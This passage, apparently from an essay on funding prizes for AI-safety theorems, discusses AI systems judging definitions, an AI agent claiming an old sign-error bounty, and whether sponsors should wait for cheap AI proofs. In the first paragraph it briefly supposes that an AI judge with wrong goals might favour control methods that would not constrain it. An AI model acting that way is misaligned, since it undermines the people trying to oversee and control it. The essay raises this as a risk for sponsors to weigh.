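
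AI could be especially useful for judging definitions. A future jury could ask AI systems to spend weeks looking for tricks that make a proposed definition trivial, and to prove theorems that follow from it. A definition that survived this search would deserve more confidence than a review by any panel could justify today. But researchers would have to trust a judge that does not exist yet, and a sponsor should hesitate to let an AI system decide which methods for controlling AI deserve money. If the system's goals were wrong, it might favor methods that would not constrain it.

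AI also changes what a sponsor gets from an old offer. In 2007 the physicist Garrett Lisi offered $100 to anyone who could find sign errors in a set of online notes, and nobody tried. In 2026 an AI agent sent in six, according to FQxI's *I Paid the Clanker*. Lisi paid, although the errors had entered the notes many years after the contest. Such a surprise matters little at $100, but a $1 million offer that stays open for a decade needs an end date and a rule about whether AI systems may claim it.

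A sponsor that expects AI to prove a stated theorem cheaply in a few years might do better to offer nothing now and wait, depending on how soon it needs the theorem. In the earlier illustration, 45 attempts cost $2.25 million and gave a 90% chance of a theorem worth $10 million, for a net gain of about $6.75 million. If there were also a 20% chance each year that developers would build dangerously powerful systems, making the theorem useless, waiting one year for AI to supply a free proof would be worth $8 million on average, more than paying researchers today. Waiting two years would be worth $6.4 million, so the sponsor would do better to pay researchers now, provided that they can deliver quickly.

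A researcher can do the work years before being paid, for example by proving a theorem in 2027 and collecting the prize in 2032. But if the prize is the same whenever the proof arrives, entrants too have a reason to wait for better AI, unless they fear that a rival will prove the theorem first. The sponsor could pay less for later results, for example by cutting the reward by 20% for each year until someone delivers the proof. This would match the theorem's falling value in the illustration and give researchers a reason to start at once, even if a jury did not settle the payment until years afterwards.
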